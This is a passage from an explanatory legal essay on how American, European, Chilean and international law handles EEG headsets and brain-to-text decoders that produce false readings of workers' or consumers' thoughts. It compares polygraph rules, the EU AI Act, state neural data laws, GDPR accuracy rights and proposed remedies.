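Using the headset to investigate missing money changes its purpose. If the company asked a driver "Did you take it?" and used EEG to judge whether the answer was true, the headset would closely fit the definition of a lie detector. A recognition test is less clear, because its seller could say that it shows what a driver knows, not whether the driver is honest. But the company would be using the test to decide whether to believe a denial, and the definition covers how an employer uses the results as well as how the device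 works.

A text decoder raises the same problem less obviously, because a decoded sentence such as "I put the envelope in my bag" is not itself an opinion on honesty. But if a manager compares it with the driver's denial and concludes that the driver lied, the decoder's output has been used to form such an opinion. The better reading is that the Act would then apply. No court seems to have decided this, and a company could object that a decoder is not a device "similar" to a polygraph.

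Suppose instead that the decoder prints "I hate this company" and the manager dismisses the driver for disloyalty. Nobody has judged the driver's honesty, so the Act probably doesn't help. Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will, meaning the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A mistaken reason is usually lawful, even if the mistake came from a language model.

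The Act's exceptions would rarely help a company that wanted to use EEG to question its drivers. One exception lets a private employer investigating a theft ask a worker to take a polygraph test, but a polygraph must record breathing, heart activity and the skin's electrical response, and an EEG headset records none of these. Even with a polygraph, the employer must reasonably suspect the worker, who must have had access to the money, and must give written notice. It also needs additional evidence before it can dismiss the worker over the result.

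#### Government employees

The Act does not cover federal, state or local government employers, so a police department or intelligence agency could use brain tests on its own staff without breaking it. Security agencies already screen employees with polygraphs. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows how such screening can flag many innocent people when very few are guilty. Its example assumes an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence generally supported. If the agency set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 innocent employees.

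Those employees may have little recourse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance. A person who loses a clearance over a false reading may therefore lose a career without any outside review of the test. Employees could still sue a government employer for violating their constitutional rights, but the lawsuit would be long and its outcome uncertain.

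### How would European law treat the same headset?

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, and it gives systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers as an example. The delivery company's fatigue alarm would therefore be outside the ban.

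A headset that scored drivers for anger or frustration would normally fall under the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The company might invoke the safety exception by arguing that angry drivers have more accidents. However, the European Commission interprets that exception narrowly in its 2025 guidelines and rejects general monitoring of stress at work as a justification. An attention score is harder to classify, because attention is neither an emotion in the ordinary sense nor quite the same as fatigue.

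The ban applies whether or not the reading is accurate. A headset that wrongly reports anger has still inferred an emotion, so a worker would not have to prove that the reading was false. The ban therefore protects against confabulation better than a rule that only required systems to be reliable, since the worker often cannot prove what they felt.

The ban might not cover a text decoder that reported what someone was thinking about but not how they felt. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes inferring intentions, but the workplace ban mentions only emotions. Decoded text such as "I'm furious with my manager" would come close to an inferred emotion, while "I'm going to look for another job" probably would not, although it could do the driver more harm.

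The company would still face other rules. The Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, and sets requirements for their testing, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Regulators applying the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, doubt that workers can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, because refusing may have consequences. Drivers' signed consent would therefore be a weak legal basis for collecting their EEG.

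The EU AI Act's workplace ban on inferring emotions does not cover police interrogations of suspects. Where national or EU law allows police to use AI systems "as polygraphs or similar tools", the Act classifies those systems as high-risk but does not ban them. A decoder that officers used to test a suspect's denials would probably count as a similar tool.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but during 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the workplace and police systems described here. The ban on inferring emotions is already in force, but until December 2027 a police lie detector that uses AI does not have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy and testing.

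### Do American neural data laws cover employees?

Several US states have added neural data to their privacy laws. Most of these laws protect "consumers", and states differ on whether that word includes a person at work.

| State | In force since | Does it cover employees? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | No. It excludes people acting in an employment context |
| California | January 2025 | Yes, if the employer is a business that the state's privacy law covers |
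| Montana | October 2025 | Unclear. It extends a genetic privacy law written mainly for testing companies |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | No. It excludes people acting in an employment context |

The delivery company's drivers would therefore have no rights under Colorado's neural data provisions when they wore the headset at work, although they would be protected if they bought one to use at home. California's law covers for-profit companies that exceed a revenue threshold or that handle or sell enough personal data. Drivers at such a company would have the right to know what data it collected and to limit some uses of that data, but the law would not stop the company from requiring them to wear the headset.

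The Australian Human Rights Commission proposes a simpler rule, which would ban workplace neurotechnology except to address the most serious health and safety risks in high-risk industries (Disability Insider, 2025). The exception might cover the fatigue alarm in a heavy truck, depending on how strictly regulators defined it. The ban would prevent an employer from using the headset to investigate the missing money, and no court would first have to decide whether a decoded sentence is an opinion about honesty.

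## Do neurorights laws protect anyone from a false reading?

Neurorights are meant to protect people's brains and mental lives from the misuse of neurotechnology. Many are still proposals, but Chile has written neurorights into its constitution, and several American states have passed laws on neural data, the legal term for information obtained by measuring the nervous system. Most of these laws regulate who may collect neural data and whom they may share it with. A company could follow all of these rules, with a customer's full consent, and still store a decoded sentence that the customer never thought.

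Ordinary privacy law often helps more with a false reading than neurorights laws do, because it may let people correct personal data or challenge a decision based on it.

### Chile and the Emotiv ruling

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect neurorights in its constitution, as Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy* (2025) reports. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity. It leaves the details to ordinary legislation, which must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

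This wording fits a stolen recording better than a false reading. If a language model invented a sentence, a company could argue that the clause doesn't cover it because it did not come from brain activity. The protection of mental integrity might be more useful, since it doesn't depend on where the words came from.

Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case about an Emotiv EEG headset bought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. Emotiv stored his recordings but did not let him export them with a free account. The company said that users had agreed to its terms and that it anonymised the data it used for research. The court decided that research required separate, express consent, ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Tech Policy Press's *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not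 Enough*, whose author submitted a brief in the case, calls this the world's first ruling to protect brain data from a consumer device.

The Emotiv case was about control of the data, and nobody asked the court to decide whether the company's readings were accurate. An order to delete everything would also remove a false reading, but only if the person knew about it and the company had not already passed it on. Chile's new general data protection law, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, includes a right to correct inaccurate data and may be more useful against false readings.

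### What counts as neural data in four states

Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut were the first American states to pass neural data laws. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, compares their definitions:

- California covers information generated by measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information "inferred from nonneural information".
- Montana also covers data "associated with neural activity". It excludes the physical effects of that activity, such as pupil dilation.
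- Connecticut covers "any information" generated by measuring the central nervous system, which means the brain and spinal cord.
- Colorado covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person.

Victory points out that companies don't currently use neural data for identification, so Colorado's law may apply to few consumer products, if any.

The consent rules also differ, according to *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025). Colorado and Connecticut require a person's consent before a company processes neural data. Montana requires separate consent for collection, use, disclosure, research, marketing and sale. California lets a business process neural data until the customer tells it to limit its use. Customers have this right only if the business uses the data to infer something about them beyond certain permitted purposes.

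Consent offers little protection against confabulation. A person who agrees to "the processing of neural data" can't foresee which false sentences a decoder will write. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) describes American privacy law as generally letting companies process data if they disclose their practices and offer certain choices. A company could accurately disclose that it decodes thoughts into text without mentioning how often the text is wrong.

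State attorneys general enforce all four laws. In California, a privacy agency also enforces the state's law, and people can sue, but only over data breaches. So none of the four laws lets someone sue merely because a decoder got their thoughts wrong.

### One false sentence under the four laws

Suppose a customer wears an EEG headset at home, and an app turns the recording into a written diary. The customer thinks about lunch, but the app writes "I left the bag by the river". The company stores both the recording and the sentence under the customer's name. The table is for a company large enough for each state's law to apply.

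| State | Is the recording protected as neural data? | Is the sentence? | Can the customer see, correct or delete the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Probably not, unless the company uses it to identify the customer | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes, as ordinary personal data |
| California | Yes | Arguable | See it and ask for a correction, but perhaps not delete it |
| Montana | Yes, if the law covers the company | Probably, as data "associated with neural activity" | Probably, if the law covers the company |
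| Connecticut | Yes | Probably | Yes |

There is doubt about Montana because the state amended a genetic privacy law. Victory notes that the law imposes duties on an "entity", which it still defines as an organisation that sells genetic tests or handles genetic data. Read literally, the law exempts a headset company that does neither. Mathews reads it as applying to anyone who handles Montana residents' neural data, which is presumably what the legislators wanted.

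The sentence exists because a headset measured the customer's brain, and that may be enough to make it neural data in Connecticut. But some EEG decoders produce much the same text when given random numbers instead of brain recordings. A company with such a decoder could argue that the sentence was generated by a language model from its training, not by the measurement. California's exclusion of information inferred from nonneural sources would strengthen this argument. The customer's claim to special protection therefore weakens as the decoder confabulates more. A judge might still be unsympathetic to a company that sold the sentence as a brain reading and then denied in court that it was one.

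The customer can avoid this dispute by relying on the older and broader category of personal data, which generally means information linked to an identifiable person. The company has filed the sentence under the customer's name, so it counts as personal data however the decoder produced it. In California, personal information also includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people have a right to see those inferences. Connecticut's 2025 amendments expressly extend the right of access to inferences.

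#### How would anyone correct it?

Mathews lists a right to correction in all four states, although the genetic law that Montana amended deals mainly with consent, access and deletion. The customer could tell the company that the sentence was false, but their only proof would be their own word. California's regulations let a business refuse a correction if it decides, based on the totality of the circumstances, that the disputed information is more likely than not accurate. A company that trusts its decoder could reach that conclusion in good faith.

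The company could also say that there is nothing to correct, because its decoder did output those words. That is irrelevant if the app presents the words as the customer's thoughts. A better correction would record that the decoder produced the sentence and that the customer denies thinking it.

A consumer who uses California's right to deletion could lose the best evidence against a false reading. The right covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, which includes the EEG recording but arguably not a sentence the company generated itself. The company might then delete the recording and keep the sentence, and nobody could test whether the decoder would have written the same thing from noise.

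### Which bills became law in 2026?

Legislators in six states introduced nine neural data bills in the first six weeks of 2026, according to a survey by the law firm Cooley (2026). Many followed the familiar pattern of requiring notice and consent and limiting sharing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026). Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) lists Vermont as the only new state with a law and Delaware's bill as awaiting signature, so the bills in Alabama, Illinois, New York and Virginia had apparently not passed by then. Four measures that became law offer very different help to someone whose brain activity has been misread.

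| Law | Signed or enacted | In force | Most relevant provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont H.814 | 18 May | On signing | Recognises a right to mental and neural data privacy |
| Vermont S.71 | 16 June | January 2028 | Lets people question some automated decisions |
| Delaware HB 380 | 2 September | January 2027 | Gives people notice, correction and human review when someone uses a report on them in an important decision |
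| California AB 1883 | 30 September | Probably January 2027 | Bans employers from collecting neural data with AI surveillance tools |

A stronger early version of Vermont's H.814, surveyed by Cooley, would have let individuals sue and required companies to delete neural data when someone withdrew consent. The final text, Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), lists six rights, including freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised access to brain activity. It doesn't define neurotechnology, impose duties on companies or provide a way to enforce the rights. A state advisory council must recommend definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027, so the legislature could still add them.

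Vermont's other law, S.71, has more practical effect. It treats neural data as sensitive and gives people access to inferences about them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026). If an automated decision based on profiling has a legal or similarly serious effect, the person may question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data, "if feasible". Connecticut grants the same right. In both states, though, only people contesting a housing decision can have the data corrected and the decision made again. Someone who lost a job over the river sentence could question the decision but could not require a new one.

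#### Delaware comes closest

Delaware's law deals most directly with the harm a false reading can do. Suppose the headset company sends the river sentence to the customer's employer, who dismisses the customer because of it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* describes duties that would apply to both companies. Before sending the report, the headset company must sign a contract requiring the employer to tell the customer the basis for the dismissal and what data it relied on. The customer can request a human review if one is technically feasible. The headset company must also give the customer the data within 30 days, name everyone who received a report in the past 24 months, and let the customer correct errors.

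These duties cover employees, whom most state privacy laws exclude. The official announcement, Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, adds that inferences count as sensitive when a company uses them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, such as a health condition. Because this test depends on how the company uses an inference, it should cover false inferences too.

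The duties apply only when one organisation sends a report to another, so they would not cover an employer that ran its own decoder. Human review may also achieve little, because the law does not require anyone to give the reviewer results from testing the decoder on noise or on other people's recordings.

#### California bans the collection

California's AB 1883 gives some protection to the delivery drivers in the earlier workplace example. The text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers, including public ones, from using AI surveillance tools that collect neural data or infer workers' emotions. A fatigue alarm would probably remain legal because employers may still use a tool to ensure safety, but searching the drivers' brain signals for a thief would not. A driver would not have to show that the decoder was wrong, or even that the employer had relied on it.

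The penalty is at most $500 per violation, which might not deter a large company unless regulators count each worker or each day as a separate violation. An earlier version would also have let employees sue, but the final law leaves enforcement mainly to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

### The federal MIND Act

Congress has not passed a law on neural data. Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A bill tracker, PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* (2025), still showed it there in mid-2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

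The U.S. Senate's *MIND Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a year to study neural data and recommend rules. The bill would not regulate companies directly. The study would cover employment, insurance and criminal justice, and could propose banning some uses even when people consent. It would also cover other data that someone could use to infer a mental state, such as eye movements and voice recordings.

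Federal agencies would eventually have to follow binding guidance on their own use of neurotechnology. The bill allows one year for the study, 180 days for draft guidance, 60 days for the binding version and another year before the prohibition takes effect. If everyone met the deadlines, the prohibition would begin about two years and eight months after the bill became law.

The bill calls for the commission to study manipulation, discrimination, security and consent, but it doesn't specifically mention how often inferences from neural data are wrong. The commission could include this under its general power to add other analysis. It would be safer to name the question in the bill, because the commission could easily study mental privacy while assuming that the inferences are correct.

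### Accuracy under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses false information more directly. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate for the purpose they use it for, and to be able to demonstrate this. Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data or add a statement to incomplete data. Under Article 18, someone who disputes a record's accuracy can have its use restricted while the organisation checks it.

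These rules would be a considerable improvement for the customer with the false diary entry. The company would have to pause its use of the sentence and explain why it considered the sentence accurate. According to European regulators' guidelines on profiling, the right to correction also covers both the data an organisation starts with and its conclusions about a person.

In *Nowak* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. This helps the customer's case because it means that opinions and assessments can qualify. But the court added that the candidate could not use the right to correction to improve his wrong answers, since they accurately recorded what he had known at the time. A headset company might similarly argue that its diary accurately records what the decoder produced. The comparison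 is weak because the candidate wrote the answers himself, while a language model wrote the diary entry.

Regulators have already faced a similar problem with chatbots. In 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority after ChatGPT falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his children, in a story that included some true details about his family. A year earlier, a task force of European regulators had concluded that warning users about errors was useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. On that view, a company could not make a decoder's false transcript lawful just by warning that it may contain mistakes.

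Spain's data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor raised the same concern about neurotechnology in a joint report. Cooley's summary of the report lists accuracy among the things businesses should assess before they deploy the technology.

A separate EU directive requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. A decoded sentence belongs with the assessments. But according to the directive's introduction, a statement in judicial proceedings counts as accurate if someone made it, even if it is untrue. Police could therefore avoid the accuracy rule by treating a decoder's transcript as the suspect's statement, so it matters that courts do not accept the transcript as something the suspect said.

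European law also does not settle what happens when neither side can prove what a person was thinking. The organisation has a duty to demonstrate accuracy, which suggests that it should lose the dispute, but a court would have to confirm that.

### What international bodies recommend

UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and covers both neural data and other data that could reveal mental states. It also warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. That warning applies whether or not a profile is accurate, so it would help someone with a false one. However, the recommendation does not bind governments.

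The OECD's 2019 recommendation on neurotechnology is also non-binding. In it, the OECD asks governments and companies to assess safety, protect personal brain data and watch for misuse. The OECD also asks for public communication that avoids hype. This would be a modest but direct safeguard if companies followed it, because people are less likely to act on a false transcript if nobody has told them that the machine reads minds.

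The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, published its own advice in September 2026 as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI: towards an infrastructure approach*. An approach that covers the whole system would help with brain-to-text decoders, because a regulator who inspected only the headset could find it working perfectly and miss the language model that generated the false sentence.

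### Do people need new rights?

Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who co-founded the Neurorights Foundation, is the best-known advocate of explicit legal protection. In *Mental privacy*, he and Szoszkiewicz base their case partly on their claim that consumer devices worn on the scalp can already infer inner language, emotion and sexual orientation, among other things. An interview with the foundation's founders by the digital rights group EFF raises the risk that, within a few years, someone could decode data from devices now on the market into words.

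These claims need careful reading because a device can "infer" something by doing slightly better than chance, and EEG decoders make many errors even with willing readers in a laboratory. The advocates' concern about the future is still reasonable, because companies may keep today's recordings until better decoders exist.

Marcello Ienca's position depends less on decoders being accurate. In 2017 he and Roberto Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. He has since described a decoder's output as a hypothesis about meaning, and a person should be able to challenge a hypothesis about their own mind. None of the four rights expressly covers such a challenge, but mental privacy could include it.

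Nita Farahany wants to protect cognitive liberty mainly by updating how courts interpret existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. She chairs a committee studying how American states should regulate mental privacy, according to an interview in The Record, so her views may influence future state laws.

Critics doubt that new rights are necessary. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argued in *Novel Neurorights* (2022) that the foundation's proposals were poorly grounded in existing scholarship and risked devaluing human rights by multiplying them. In the headline of *New Neurotechnology Is Blurring the Lines around Mental Privacy*, Scientific American also asked whether new rights are necessary.

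The critics have a good argument about false readings in particular, because existing law sometimes protects people from punishment for beliefs they don't hold. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a New Jersey police officer picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother, and his superiors demoted him because they wrongly concluded that he supported the candidate. The US Supreme Court ruled that he could sue for a violation of his free speech rights, even though he had not been expressing a political view. Refugee law follows similar reasoning when a government persecutes someone for an opinion it wrongly attributes to them.

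A government employee demoted over a falsely decoded political opinion could make the same argument as Heffernan. But most constitutional rights in the United States restrain governments, not private companies, and *Heffernan* would not help someone whose decoded sentence was not political. Advocates can fairly reply that people need protection they can use without years of litigation.

#### Should laws regulate data or uses?

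Other critics want more regulation than the neural data laws provide, but aimed at a different target. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues that laws based on use would protect people without stopping basic research. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, thinks it is not enough to add neural data to the list of sensitive data. The World Economic Forum (2025) points out that muscle sensors and eye tracking can also reveal intentions or mental states, and that new products combine them.

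The risk of false readings is a strong argument for regulating how inferred thoughts are used, whatever data they come from. An employer who dismisses someone over a thought the software invented does the same harm whether the software used EEG, typing speed or a facial expression. A rule against basing employment decisions on inferred thoughts would cover all three, while California's definition of neural data would cover only EEG.

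The Neurorights Foundation's reply is mostly practical. Its briefing, *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, reports that legislators in all four of the early states considered wider coverage and rejected it. Companies that make other sensors opposed this, while neural data bills passed almost unanimously, 38 to 0 and 76 to 0 in California. The foundation also considers data from other sensors much less sensitive. That may be true of a heart rate by itself, but it is less convincing when software combines several signals to guess what someone feels.

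Rules about collection are also easier to enforce. An inspector can see that workers are wearing headsets, but it may be hard to prove that a manager dismissed someone because of a decoded sentence rather than the reason given in the dismissal letter. California's workplace law uses both approaches by banning a type of data in one setting where people have little power to refuse.

### Does privacy law make decoders more convincing?

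When legislators describe neural data as a record of people's thoughts, they may encourage the belief that decoders can read thoughts. Victory warns that neural data laws can reinforce "neurohype", the exaggeration of what neurotechnology can do. Some legal advice already contains this exaggeration. In its 2026 survey, Cooley tells companies that neural data offers "direct and unfiltered insight" into a person's cognitive and emotional state. That is nearly the opposite of the truth for a decoder that passes a weak signal through a language model.

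The problem could also arise in a dispute, where someone who demands that a company delete "my private thoughts" seems to concede that the decoded sentences are their thoughts. A company could advertise that its product is powerful enough to need a special law. The comparison of raw brain data to crude oil in Tech Policy Press' article has a similar weakness. Refining separates what was already in the oil, but a language model can add details, such as a river and a bag, that were never in the recording.

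No experiment seems to have tested whether privacy laws make people trust decoders more. The earlier research on irrelevant neuroscience makes the effect plausible, but the term "mind-reading" in a news story may influence readers far more than a statute they have never seen.

Limits on collecting brain data also prevent false readings, without anyone having to prove an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company decodes recordings from 10,000 customers and its software writes a damaging false sentence about 1 percent of them, or 100 people. If the law requires opt-in consent and only 2,000 customers agree, the number falls to 20. Consent rules therefore reduce the total harm, but each person who agrees still faces a 1 percent risk.

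This benefit seems more certain than the harm from an exaggerated definition, and legislators can keep the benefit while removing much of the exaggeration. A statute could describe decoded text as "an estimate that may be wrong" and state that protecting the text does not imply it reflects what the person thought. The person could then demand its deletion without appearing to admit anything.

### Provisions that would help directly

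A duty to validate would address false readings directly. Before a company sold decoded text or used it to make a decision about someone, it would have to publish the same validation results that a court should demand for a decoded transcript. This duty would cover employers and insurers, whereas the scientific review that the UN Secretary-General recommends applies only to evidence offered in court.

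American regulators can already require accuracy tests after harm has occurred. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Employees had followed some of them around the store or accused them in front of others. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to test the accuracy of any similar system it used later. A neural data law could require such tests before anyone is falsely accused.

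Bans on specific uses would help where testing is unlikely to be good enough. Nobody has a reliable way to check a decoder of spontaneous thoughts, so a legislature could forbid employers, insurers and police from basing decisions on its output. Montana already stops businesses from giving neural data to employers and to health, life or long-term care insurers without the person's express consent. It also requires a warrant, or a subpoena based on probable cause, before the government obtains the data. Neither rule stops someone who lawfully obtains a recording from believing a false transcript of it.

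A right to contest an inference needs a rule for cases where nobody can establish the truth. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 has a good one. When someone disputes an entry in their credit file, the agency must normally investigate within 30 days and delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. Under the same rule, a company would have to delete the river sentence unless it had independent evidence that the customer had thought it. It would almost never have such evidence. A company that regularly sold decoded thoughts to employers might already count as a reporting agency under the Act, though no court appears to have considered this.

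Even a well-written right can be hard to enforce. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses could claim damages in federal court for the false flags, because the rest had not shown concrete harm. If a company keeps a false reading of someone's thoughts in its private files, that person might face the same obstacle, so a new law should also let a regulator act on their behalf.

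During a dispute, the company should have to keep the files needed to rerun the decoder, locked so that it can use them only for testing. The person could then have an expert rerun the search on noise before everything is deleted. Privacy laws usually encourage companies to keep less data. An exception for disputed readings would have to be short and narrow, because the same files would let someone try a different decoder on the same brain.
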